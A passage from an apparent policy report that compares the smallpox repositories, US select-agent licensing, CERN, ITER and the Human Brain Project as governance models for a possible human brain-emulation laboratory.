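Parker's death was a strong argument for keeping smallpox in fewer laboratories, but that argument applies only partly to emulation. Every additional laboratory adds to the chance of an epidemic because a virus can escape and spread without anyone's help, whereas an emulation file spreads only if a person or a program copies it. Birmingham is more useful as a warning about the risks of closing laboratories. If a treaty gave existing groups a year to stop scanning human tissue, some might rush to finish while their experienced staff were leaving for other jobs.

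### How WHO approves research and inspects the sites

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set a date for destroying both collections. It has repeatedly postponed the destruction to allow more research, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

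The WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has overseen all research with live variola virus since 1999, and a scientific subcommittee considers each proposal. Under WHO rules, a laboratory outside the two sites may hold no more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material. This limit is a working precedent for capping how much brain tissue an ordinary laboratory may image.

Since 2007 the Assembly has required WHO to inspect both sites every two years. WHO (2018) describes one such visit, to Atlanta in May 2017. The team spent one of its five days there touring the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the storage area and an isolation hospital. Two inspectors were allowed into the long-term virus store. The team graded problems from 1, where an improvement was advisable, to 3, which required immediate correction, and found none at grade 3. The problems it did find included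 training records that lacked the trainer's signature and some filters that were missing from the maintenance schedule.

The inspectors saw nobody working with the virus, though in 2017 they watched a recorded video of one transfer of material. WHO schedules its visits during the annual shutdown, after the laboratory has been disinfected, so that inspectors can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. They examined the stocks and the logbooks, but American regulators carried out the yearly inventory check. The inspections are therefore mostly about safety, and they give good evidence that the building is sound and the procedures are sensible, but weaker evidence about what the staff do for the rest of the year.

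An emulation laboratory would need a different kind of inspection from a pathogen laboratory, because checking its air filters would not reveal whether its computers were running someone without consent. Inspectors would need to see the laboratory working, and equipment that the host did not control would have to count the running emulations.

WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight visits to Atlanta and seven to the Russian site since 2009, about one every two and a half years at each. The latest were to Russia in November 2025 and to Atlanta in April and May 2026. WHO's summary of the Atlanta visit again reported nothing that needed immediate correction.

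### A weapons programme in a host state

The worst failure of the two-site system happened largely outside the authorised sites. The Soviet Union, which hosted one of the collections, was also developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that the military had kept about 20 tonnes of weaponised virus. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that figure, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had run an illegal biological weapons programme.

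Part of the work took place at VECTOR, an institute in Siberia. When British and American experts visited in January 1991, a laboratory worker told one of them, the British microbiologist David Kelly, that the institute was working with smallpox. That remark alone was evidence of a violation, because only the Moscow institute was authorised to hold the virus.

This is the kind of warning sign that the 1946 atomic plan was meant to provide, but it came late and had few consequences. WHO's inspectors had no right to enter Soviet military sites, and Western governments learned most of what they knew from defectors. In 1994 Russia moved its authorised collection from Moscow to VECTOR, and the Assembly accepted the new site. The decision brought a former weapons laboratory under regular inspection, which was probably better than leaving it outside, but it also left VECTOR unpunished for breaking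 the rule.

Restricting who could hold the virus did not restrain the Soviet government, because the government itself broke the restriction. A government hosting the only authorised emulation laboratory could likewise run it impeccably, learn from the people who worked there, and build a second one at a military base. The authorised laboratory might make this easier by giving the government's scientists a lawful reason to train. Putting the single laboratory outside the great powers' territory would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

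### Vials nobody remembered

In 2014 a researcher found six vials of freeze-dried smallpox virus from the 1950s while clearing out a Food and Drug Administration storage unit on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. Tests showed that the virus in two of the vials was still alive, and the CDC later destroyed all six with WHO observers present.

The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quotes a review that found neither agency had made any one person fully responsible for the space and its contents. WHO's count of collections in the 1970s relied on laboratories and governments to report what they held, and they could not report vials they had forgotten. The United States hosted an authorised site and had good reason to be careful, yet its declaration was incomplete for more than 30 years.

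Emulation researchers could leave behind similar remnants. A drive of brain images from an abandoned project might sit in a university cupboard, and its owner might not know that the images had become good enough to use for emulation. States could reduce this danger by having laboratories register human brain data before many collections existed, whereas WHO could begin counting smallpox stocks only after scientists had been exchanging samples for decades. But drives are easier to miss than vials, because they do not look dangerous and anyone can copy them.

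Controlling physical stocks also protects the world less than it once did, because advances in making viruses from published genetic sequences have created another possible source. The National Academies discuss these advances.

### What a host has to disclose

On 16 September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded during repairs at VECTOR, starting a fire and badly burning a worker. Russian officials said the room had contained no dangerous biological material. That may well be true, but WHO's list shows no inspection of VECTOR from February 2019 until October 2023, more than four years after the explosion. The pandemic probably explains much of the gap, since the Atlanta laboratory also went three years without an inspection, but the system had no procedure for sending an international team soon after an accident.

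The same question about Russian openness arose when a 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk died on 2 October 2026 after being admitted to hospital with severe pneumonia. The institute belongs to Rospotrebnadzor, the federal agency that also runs VECTOR. Russia told WHO that there had been no laboratory accident and that tests of the worker and her contacts had found no high-threat pathogen. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) records that the cause of death remained unconfirmed. Young's *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (2026) reports that authorities at first monitored nearly 200 contacts.

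None of this shows that plague escaped, but outsiders cannot determine whether it did. WHO first heard of the death from the press, and Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026) points out that no international agreement would require Russia to admit a containment failure. An emulation treaty could impose such a duty, but a host that had lost a file would still be tempted to conceal the loss unless the other members also received the security logs.

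WHO's inspections of the American site now depend on American goodwill. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January that the country had left WHO, which inspects its smallpox virus. A statement with the same title from HHS, which oversees CDC, said that remaining contact with WHO would be limited to completing the exit. WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta three months later, and inspections also continued in Russia during the war in Ukraine. To avoid this dependence, an emulation treaty would need a clause like Urenco's that binds the host even after it withdraws.

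### Licensing more than 200 laboratories

The United States regulates most other dangerous germs through the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin must register. Applicants list the rooms, the agents, the people who will have access and their planned work. Inspectors visit before issuing a certificate, which usually lasts three years. Smallpox is on the list too, so the Atlanta site answers to these regulators as well as to WHO.

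Before 2001, American law required laboratories to register if they shipped such pathogens, but not if they only kept them. After the anthrax letters of that year, Congress required laboratories that kept them to register too.

Everyone with access must pass an FBI check of electronic records, which is valid for three years. The FBI searches for specific disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. In 2024 it identified 18 people who had to be refused access. The FBI can learn little from these records about what someone with a clean record intends to do.

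The Federal Select Agent Program reported the following figures for 2024.

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered bodies | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved transfers | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, for example through a spill or a bite from an infected animal. None of those reported in 2024 made anyone ill. Only 83 came from registered bodies, and the other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories where staff handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, 876 were at unregistered laboratories.

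These figures show a limit on restricting natural pathogens. A hospital can acquire a dangerous bacterium because a sick person walks in. States could confine smallpox to two sites only because it no longer occurs in nature. Emulation resembles smallpox in this respect because nobody produces a finished emulation by accident, so a treaty would not need to excuse innocent possession in the same way.

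Laboratories recovered the material in one of the nine losses and attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as using a sample without updating the inventory. Sloppy records would cause a harder problem at an emulation laboratory. If its log listed six copies of a file and staff found only five, investigators would have to work out whether someone had deleted the sixth or taken it.

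The number of registered bodies will not be comparable from year to year, because the list of agents changes. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) removed three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, from the list in January 2025. They had been among the agents laboratories registered most often.

Licensed laboratories do not always report infections to regulators. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, and the university failed to report it. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, uncovered the infection the following year by requesting the university's records. CDC then suspended the university's work on listed agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Inspectors had not discovered the infection, and the group could do so only because the university was public and had to release its records.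 A secretive emulation laboratory would have no such outside check unless its treaty provided for one.

Regulators may also be too close to the laboratories they oversee. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2017 that the program was not structurally independent, because both agencies that run it have high-containment laboratories of their own. One of them, CDC, had reported in June 2014 that some of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax (ContagionLive, *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?*). An international body that both ran an emulation laboratory and inspected it would have the same conflict of interest. The inspectors could instead report to a separate body with its own budget.

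### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010.

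Much of the scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores in Ivins's care. The spores in the letters included a few unusual genetic variants. Investigators tested more than a thousand samples of the same strain, gathered from laboratories in several countries, for those variants. Every sample with all of the variants traced back to Ivins's flask. At least a hundred people could have had access to the flask or to samples taken from it, so the FBI relied on other evidence, such as his late nights in the laboratory, to identify him.

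In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source but said the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's case. Ivins remains the most likely culprit on the public evidence, but no court has tested that conclusion.

To investigate the anthrax letters, the FBI needed help from the few people who understood anthrax, including Ivins, who examined the letters. Brain emulation is a smaller field, so investigators of a stolen file might easily have to consult the thief. They would do better with their own experts who had never worked at the laboratory. The FBI also spent years pursuing another former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth $5.8 million. An emulation laboratory that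 could not trace a theft might likewise lose good staff to suspicion.

The background checks that followed the letters would not have stopped Ivins, who kept his access to anthrax for several years after they began. In 2010 President Obama ordered tighter rules for the most dangerous agents, and laboratories that hold these must now keep assessing whether staff are suitable. Such monitoring might reveal that someone is becoming unstable or resentful. It would be less likely to detect a calm employee with a political motive, like the physicists who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

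### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew anthrax from a supposedly dead sample sent by Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway used radiation to kill spores before sending them out for uses such as testing detection equipment, and the rules did not treat killed spores as dangerous. The Defense Department found that Dugway had been shipping samples with live spores for about a decade, though no one became ill. Its review that July counted 86 laboratories that had received them, in the United States and seven other countries. The total later rose to nearly 200 as officials traced samples that recipients had passed on.

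Dugway's staff recorded every batch as harmless in good faith, because their tests after irradiation had missed some surviving anthrax spores. An inspector who compared the shipping records with the inventory would have found that they matched. A recipient discovered the error by testing its sample.

An emulation laboratory might make the same mistake by releasing part of a person's brain map in the belief that it was too incomplete to run. It would therefore need an independent team to try running any data before releasing it. Licensed laboratories would probably exchange data more often than a single laboratory would release it, so they would have more chances to make this mistake, just as Dugway had many chances because it supplied so many laboratories.

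### How the two systems compare

The two systems control different pathogens under different laws, and licensing covers far more work, so comparing raw counts of failures would be unfair to licensing. A few differences between the systems are still informative.

| | Smallpox virus | US select agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised holders | 2 laboratories worldwide | 230 registered bodies in 2024 |
| International inspection | About every two and a half years at each site | None, apart from the smallpox site |
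| National inspection | US regulators check the Atlanta inventory yearly | 196 inspections in 2024 |
| Material outside the system | Soviet weapons stock, forgotten vials | Two finds in 2024 outside registered rooms or inventories |
| Worst insider case | None known | The 2001 anthrax letters, if the FBI is right |
| Who approves research | A WHO committee, for each project with live virus | The laboratory, with regulators approving changes to its registered work |

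Having fewer sites has not led to more frequent international inspection. American regulators carried out 196 inspections in one year across 230 organizations, an average of almost one each, though some had several and some had none. WHO has only two smallpox laboratories to inspect, yet it visits each once every two or three years. Its visits are long and its reports are public, but a single emulation laboratory would not automatically get more scrutiny than licensed ones. The laboratory's founders would have to fund that scrutiny and require it in the treaty.

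The weakness of the smallpox system was that it missed some stocks of the virus. The Soviet stock and the forgotten vials were outside the two laboratories, so more frequent visits to Atlanta and Moscow would not have found them. Because only those two laboratories were allowed to hold the virus, it was easy to tell that both were unauthorized once someone had found them. Licensing also has difficulty detecting undeclared material, and the two finds in 2024 were at places that regulators already knew about.

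Concentration reduces the risk from insiders, because fewer people can reach the virus. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has one chance in 100,000 of becoming a thief or saboteur in any year. The chance that at least one will do so within 30 years is about 93% among 8,902 people and about 6% among 200. This advantage depends on the number of people, so five emulation laboratories with 400 staff each would contain as many potential thieves as one laboratory with 2,000. A single laboratory would be safer in this respect only if it needed fewer staff overall or gave a smaller share of them access to the files.

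Research has continued under both systems. By 2021 regulators had approved two antiviral drugs against smallpox, and WHO reported that the research programme was meeting its aims. Russia licensed its own drug, NIOCH-14, on 4 October 2022, according to slides published by the National Academies. Doctors have used one of the Western drugs, tecovirimat, against the related disease mpox, but in a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo it did not heal patients' sores faster. Two laboratories under close supervision can evidently do useful work when the aims are narrow and well understood.

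They may be worse at finding new questions. WHO reported that every project with live virus that the subcommittee approved for 2013 and 2014 extended earlier work. By contrast, the American program approved 126 new research aims in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the American program covers dozens of agents rather than a single virus, and the smallpox committee's purpose is to keep work with live virus to a minimum. But nobody yet knows which emulation methods will work, so a committee that mostly renewed existing projects could do real harm.

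Licensing can also cause delays. At least one of the seven new organizations that American regulators registered in 2024 had applied in 2019. An emulation regime that relied on competition between laboratories would have little of it if new laboratories had to wait five years for a license.

Much smallpox research avoids the live virus. Scientists at other laboratories study related viruses, such as the vaccinia virus used in vaccines, and the two authorised sites then test the results against the smallpox virus itself. Emulation research could work the same way, with many laboratories developing methods on flies and mice and one authorised laboratory applying them to people. This would preserve most of the variety in the early research, but it would help less with problems that appear only in a human brain, such as whether an emulated person's memory remains sound over years.

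### Two rival hosts

Placing one collection in each superpower made the smallpox arrangement acceptable to both. Neither relies on the other for access to the virus, so neither can be cut off as Iran was from Eurodif. If one government closed its laboratory to foreigners, the other could continue to develop drugs and vaccines.

The arrangement lets each host see very little of what the other is doing. Two representatives from VECTOR observed WHO's 2017 visit to Atlanta, but the authorised laboratory they saw was in its annual shutdown, and the inspectors excluded them from private discussions and the presentation of findings. The system does not let Russia or the United States send observers into the other's military laboratories, where the Soviet weapons programme shows a host would be most likely to cheat.

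Mutual suspicion has also made it hard to end the arrangement. Destroying both collections would leave each side wondering whether the other had kept a secret one. *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, an old opinion article in The Scientist, argued that destroying civilian stocks would not resolve questions about secret military work. Critics of retention reasonably answer that laboratories can make vaccines without live variola. Asher reports that a 2010 review commissioned by WHO found no essential public health purpose for keeping the stocks. The two hosts have kept them anyway, and the Assembly has no practical way to force their destruction.

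Rival powers negotiating over emulation might well settle for one laboratory each. They would not have to agree on a single host, and each would have some protection if the other misbehaved. But every other country would depend on two governments instead of one, and closing the laboratories later would be very difficult because neither government would want to stop first. Under this design, each host would need to accept the other's staff as permanent employees, with access to the computers while emulations were running. These staff would notice far more than observers who visited a switched-off laboratory every two years.

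## CERN and ITER: what it takes to run one international laboratory

Each of the two smallpox laboratories belongs to the country it stands in, but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to 25 member states. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members, including China, Russia and the United States. CERN has worked well for seven decades. ITER's builders started work in 2010 and hoped to switch the reactor on in 2018, but they now expect to start fusion experiments in 2035.

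### Who controls CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in a governing Council. A simple majority decides most questions. Two-thirds of all members must approve a new programme or the appointment or dismissal of the Director-General, and all must approve the admission of a new member. Each member's contribution depends on its national income. On CERN's published scale for 2026, Germany pays 252 million Swiss francs and Estonia pays 2 million.

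| | Votes | Share of 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, United Kingdom, France, Italy | 4 | 58% |
| Spain, Netherlands, Switzerland, Poland | 4 | 19% |
| The other 17 members | 17 | 23% |

The 17 smallest contributors could therefore replace the Director-General, even though together they pay less than a quarter of the budget. This matters little in particle physics, because nobody gains much power by taking over an accelerator. At an emulation laboratory, a large state might use aid or trade deals to win over 17 small members and then install a director of its choice.

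CERN uses a safeguard against this for some decisions. The cover sheet of its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows that the Finance Committee could recommend the report only with a majority of the states voting and the support of members who pay at least 51% of contributions. An emulation treaty could require the same double majority to appoint a director. It could require unanimity to release a file, as Urenco's partners do for technology transfers.

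Large contributors also have power beyond their votes, because CERN cannot build much without their money. CERN wants to follow its present collider with a larger one costing about €16 billion. In 2024 the German research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of €4 billion to €5 billion (Research Professional News, *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*). The Council now hopes to be ready to decide by 2028 (Nikhef, *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, 2026).

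CERN's members do not have to join every programme. Each must take part in at least one basic programme, and it pays for and votes on only the programmes it has joined. This helps CERN keep members with different interests. The same rule could be dangerous at an emulation laboratory, because cautious countries might pay for mapping mouse brains and stay out of human work, leaving the riskiest programme to the members keenest on it.

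The Convention also forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. CERN has no inspectors to enforce this rule and has had little need for them.

### What the host countries promise

CERN's site straddles the border between Switzerland and France. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), Swiss officials may not enter the premises without the Director-General's consent, and no authority may search, requisition or confiscate CERN's property. Switzerland must make it easy for members' representatives to enter the country, whatever its relations with their governments.

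The same agreement leaves Switzerland free to take any precautions it needs for its own security, but it must then contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow and agree on measures to protect the laboratory's interests. Switzerland can also call up CERN's Swiss employees for military service. The Director-General can exempt a short list of people agreed with the government, but in a mobilisation can only ask the government to defer service for the others.

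The *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (United Nations, 2016) also lets both host countries' emergency services enter CERN without asking after a serious fire or accident that calls for immediate action. If a host decides that the emergency endangers its security, it takes command on the site. It must tell CERN at once and consult it about methods, but the host alone makes the decision.

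These terms suit a physics laboratory, where the most likely emergency is a fire or a helium leak. At an emulation laboratory, a host could declare an emergency, seize the computer hall and claim to be following the treaty. Members could reduce this risk by letting firefighters in but having the files lock automatically when they arrive, with the keys held abroad.

Immunity could also shield staff who mistreated an emulated person, because the host state's police could not enter the laboratory to investigate without the director's consent. CERN's Director-General has a duty to lift an employee's immunity when it obstructs justice, and the Council can lift the Director-General's own. Neither safeguard would help an emulated person who could not reach anyone outside the laboratory, so an emulation treaty would need to give inspectors a right of entry that the director could not refuse.

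### Why CERN is a poor test of a closed laboratory

CERN's Convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. By the end of 2025 it was storing more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data from its main experiments for scientists to use. According to CERN, the network that shares these data among computer centres around the world moved an average of over 70 gigabytes a second that year.

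CERN also has no exclusive right to build colliders, so a country that leaves may build its own, and nobody has to search the world for secret ones.

CERN's record is good evidence that many countries can pay for a large laboratory, share it and keep it running through changes of government. People who want a "CERN for AI" often cite it. But it provides little evidence about whether the same countries could protect a dangerous secret or keep the host country from seizing it, because CERN has never had one that anyone would want to seize.

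### Two detectors on one ring

CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collides beams of protons in a 27-kilometre ring. Scientists usually trust a surprising result once another laboratory has repeated it, but no other laboratory could reach the LHC's energies. Physicists therefore built two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the ring so that they could check one detector's results against the other's. Each detector is run by a separate team of several thousand people, with its own leaders and data.

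The teams look for the same particles with different equipment. CMS bends the paths of charged particles with one very strong magnetic coil, while ATLAS uses a weaker coil surrounded by much larger magnets. CMS measures the energy of photons with crystals, and ATLAS uses liquid argon. A fault in one of these technologies would be unlikely to produce the same false signal in the other detector.

On 4 July 2012 the ATLAS and CMS teams both announced a new particle that matched predictions of the Higgs boson, which physicists had been seeking for decades. Each team had found more pairs of photons, and more groups of four electrons or muons, than known processes could explain. ATLAS put the particle's mass at about 126.5 gigaelectronvolts and CMS at about 125.3, a difference of less than 1%. In each experiment, known processes alone had about one chance in a few million of producing so large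 an excess. Because the teams had reached nearly the same mass with different instruments and separate analyses, a mistake by one of them was no longer a plausible explanation.

Agreement between the detectors has also misled physicists. In December 2015 both teams reported a small excess of photon pairs at around 750 gigaelectronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers trying to explain it. By August 2016 the teams had collected more data and the excess had disappeared, which showed that the agreement had been a coincidence.

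The detectors can also share a fault. Late in 2025, engineers working on upgrades found that a widely used power chip could fail after exposure to radiation. They have identified the cause and are testing remedies.

An emulation laboratory could copy this rivalry most easily by having two teams do the modelling. Checking a human scan would be harder. ATLAS and CMS each record their own collisions, but each brain is unique, and preparing it for the microscope destroys it. Both modelling teams would therefore start from the same images and inherit any errors in them, though they could at least trace the neurons independently and compare results.

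A second team would also give more people access to the files, a problem ATLAS and CMS never had. Two rival teams at one site would still depend on the same management. If an emulation laboratory's council lost interest in a method, or a faction took over the building, the second team could not carry on elsewhere, whereas a separately licensed laboratory might.

### CERN's break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its scientists took part under a five-year cooperation agreement. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

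The Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion. In December 2023 it decided not to renew the agreement, which renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, by which time many people had already moved or left. In September 2024 a CERN spokesman put the number still affected at under 500 (Dawn, *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*). In late November, blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported fewer than 350.

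CERN tried to limit the harm to individuals. Russians employed by institutes outside Russia could stay, and colleagues helped about 90 people find such posts. They gave priority to those who could not safely go home and those who kept the accelerator or experiments running. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace equipment worth 50 million Swiss francs and cover 2.3 million francs a year in running costs.

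The Council kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, but the two may not begin new projects. Several hundred of the original 1,000 scientists had come from that institute. Supporters say the decision keeps a channel open. Critics told Physics Today that Russia supplies nearly 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its employees, and that the institute works with dozens of Russian institutes under sanctions. The exception considerably weakens CERN's break with Russia, but it also leaves CERN with a working link to Russian physics that it could expand after the war.

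CERN could safely let trained people go because it had already published what they knew. If a closed emulation laboratory expelled a member country, the staff who went home could help start a rival project, as British staff did after the Second World War. The laboratory could hardly let departing students use its data for another year. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from the Russian town where the joint institute is, warned that young Russians cut off from CERN might turn to China or use their skills for the military.

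CERN also had more than two years to hand the Russians' work to others. An angry government might recall its scientists from an emulation laboratory overnight, so the laboratory should ensure that staff from more than one country can run each important system.

Expelling a full member would be harder than letting an agreement lapse. CERN's Convention allows expulsion by a two-thirds vote, but only if the member has failed to fulfil its obligations, and it is unclear whether invading a neighbour would count. ITER's rules do not allow members to be expelled, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Russia therefore remains a full member, even though the project is in Europe and gets almost half its money from the European Union.

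Keeping a hostile member would mean letting its staff keep learning the laboratory's methods. The emulation treaty could make expulsion safer by separating membership of the laboratory from the ban on human emulation outside it. An expelled country could then lose its seat, its staff's access and its share of the results, while inspectors kept the right to visit its territory, though it might refuse to let them in. Under licensing, the same country would still have a laboratory at home, which would give it a reason to stay in the treaty but also the means to break it.

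### Building ITER from seven members' parts

ITER grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The European Union covers nearly half the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States split the rest equally. Members contribute mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to France, so that their companies learn to build fusion equipment.

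This has spread know-how as intended. According to ITER, the head of Russia's ITER agency, Anatoly Krasilnikov, has said that Russia is building on the project to advance its national fusion programme. An emulation laboratory meant to remain the only one would have to avoid spreading know-how this way. If each member made scanning equipment for it, each would have a factory that could later supply a secret project.

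Making parts in many places also complicated assembly. ITER's vacuum vessel consists of nine steel sectors, each over 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally going to make seven and South Korea two, but in 2016 they agreed that Europe would make five and Korea four, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe's contractors did not finish their last sector until 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

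The sectors have to fit together closely enough for welders to join them. In 2022 ITER announced that some had edges outside the permitted dimensions and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. The next year, engineers lifted out the one module they had installed so they could repair it. They began installing modules again in April 2025.

Russia makes parts of ITER's superconducting magnets and vessel, as well as measuring instruments, according to European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026). In July 2022 a European official expected transport sanctions to delay deliveries, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). Each side depends on the other, since Europe cannot easily replace the parts and Russia would lose its place in the leading fusion experiment if it stopped sending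 them.

### ITER's cost and schedule

ITER has no single price, because each member pays its own manufacturers in its own currency. The figures below are rough estimates of its construction cost.

| Plan | Main target | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | First plasma in 2018 | About €5 billion |
| 2016 | First plasma in 2025 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | Fusion experiments with deuterium in 2035 | About €25 billion |

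The 2018 and 2035 dates are not quite comparable. "First plasma" meant a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the 2024 plan skips that test and starts with a more complete machine. Useful research is therefore delayed by less than the 17 years between the two dates. Under the 2024 plan, experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture ITER will finally use, start in 2039 instead of 2035.

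Assembly has since gone faster than planned. Crews installed the sixth of the nine modules in July 2026, almost six months early, which ITER credits to experience with earlier modules. The operation took 30 hours and more than 100 people. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that crews lowered the seventh between two others in November, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, and expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027.

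When World Nuclear News reported on the sixth module, none of this had changed the 2035 date. Twelve robots still have to weld the sectors into one vessel without distorting it (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). Even if ITER meets the date, it will have taken 25 years from the start of construction, compared with less than three from General Groves's appointment to the first atomic test.

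### Which delays an emulation laboratory would share

ITER cannot do any experiments until all nine sectors are in place and welded together, but a scanning plant could start work with its first microscope. The sceptics' 16,000 fast microscopes would together scan a brain in a year. If manufacturers delivered them at a steady 4,000 a year and each started scanning on arrival, they would finish the brain in about two years and ten months, with some 4,700 microscopes still to be delivered. If a member that had supplied a fifth of the full set withdrew and took its microscopes home, a one-year scan would take 15 months.

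The LHC's magnets are a better guide to this kind of construction than ITER's vessel. Between 2001 and 2006, three companies in France, Italy and Germany made 1,232 superconducting magnets under CERN's supervision, according to a CERN brochure. That is about 200 a year, far short of 4,000, although a microscope is much smaller and simpler than a 15-metre magnet. If several firms made the same item, one late or careless firm would slow the project without stopping it.

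The disadvantage is that several countries would then know how to make a complete microscope. Members could instead follow ITER and divide the parts, with one country making lasers, another cameras and a third the moving stages. No member could then build a scanning plant with only the parts it made, but construction would be slower because every microscope would have to wait for the slowest supplier.

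Members would want contracts for their own companies under either arrangement. CERN compares what each country's firms earn from it with what the country pays, and can limit some tenders to firms from countries where this balance is poor. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists France and Switzerland, the two hosts, as having a good balance for supply contracts to February 2027, and Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest contributors, as having a poor one. An emulation laboratory that corrected such imbalances might have to buy from a slower supplier, or from one with weaker security.

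Budget disputes and sanctions on shipments would also recur, because they arise when many governments run a project, whatever it builds. A design fault would do more harm in a plant of identical units than in a one-off reactor. If all 16,000 microscopes contained the same bad chip, as the detectors at CERN nearly did, engineers might have to repair every one. Buying two designs would limit the damage, but the software would then have to match images from both.

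Brain images would pose the same problem of fit as ITER's parts. Neurons run through many blocks of tissue, so images from microscopes in different halls would have to join up at every edge. Poor calibration would be easier to correct than a warped steel sector, as long as the tissue survived for another scan. A mistake in preserving the brain could not be corrected, and the laboratory would have to find another donor.

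If members built the plant before a model of how neurons change had worked in mice, they might spend billions on scans that nobody could yet use. ITER committed to its design too early in a similar way. Its designers chose their superconductors before newer materials made stronger magnets practical, and private companies are now building smaller tokamaks with the newer materials. An emulation laboratory could wait until the modelling had succeeded in animals before ordering most of its microscopes, and then buy a newer design.

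## The Human Brain Project and the mapping of brains by many laboratories

In 2013 the European Union promised about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project (HBP), whose founder had said he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project ended in 2023 without doing so. Meanwhile, more loosely organised groups of laboratories mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation has to copy, whereas CERN and ITER set out to build larger versions of machines that already worked. The brain projects are therefore the most direct evidence of how many scientific ideas the field might lose if one laboratory did all the work on emulation.

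### How Blue Brain became a billion-euro project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, became known for experiments on how the timing of signals between two neurons changes the strength of their connection. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project, which simulated a small piece of rat cortex on an IBM supercomputer. Waldrop reported in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (2012) that Markram's team drew on about 20,000 experiments. They modelled each neuron with all its branches and ion channels, the pores that determine when it fires. By 2008 they had linked about 10,000 of these model neurons into one column of cortex, and by early 2012 they had simulated 100 connected columns.

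Markram believed that modellers should get the smallest parts right first and work upwards. He argued that if they left out detail, they could not be sure the model's behaviour had anything to do with how a brain works. Kevan Martin, a neuroscientist in Zurich, objected that the simulated tissue received nothing from sense organs, sent nothing to the rest of a brain and did almost nothing interesting. Most other modellers were using much simpler neurons to study abilities such as recognising patterns. An emulation laboratory would have to choose between the same two approaches, and neuroscientists still disagree about them.

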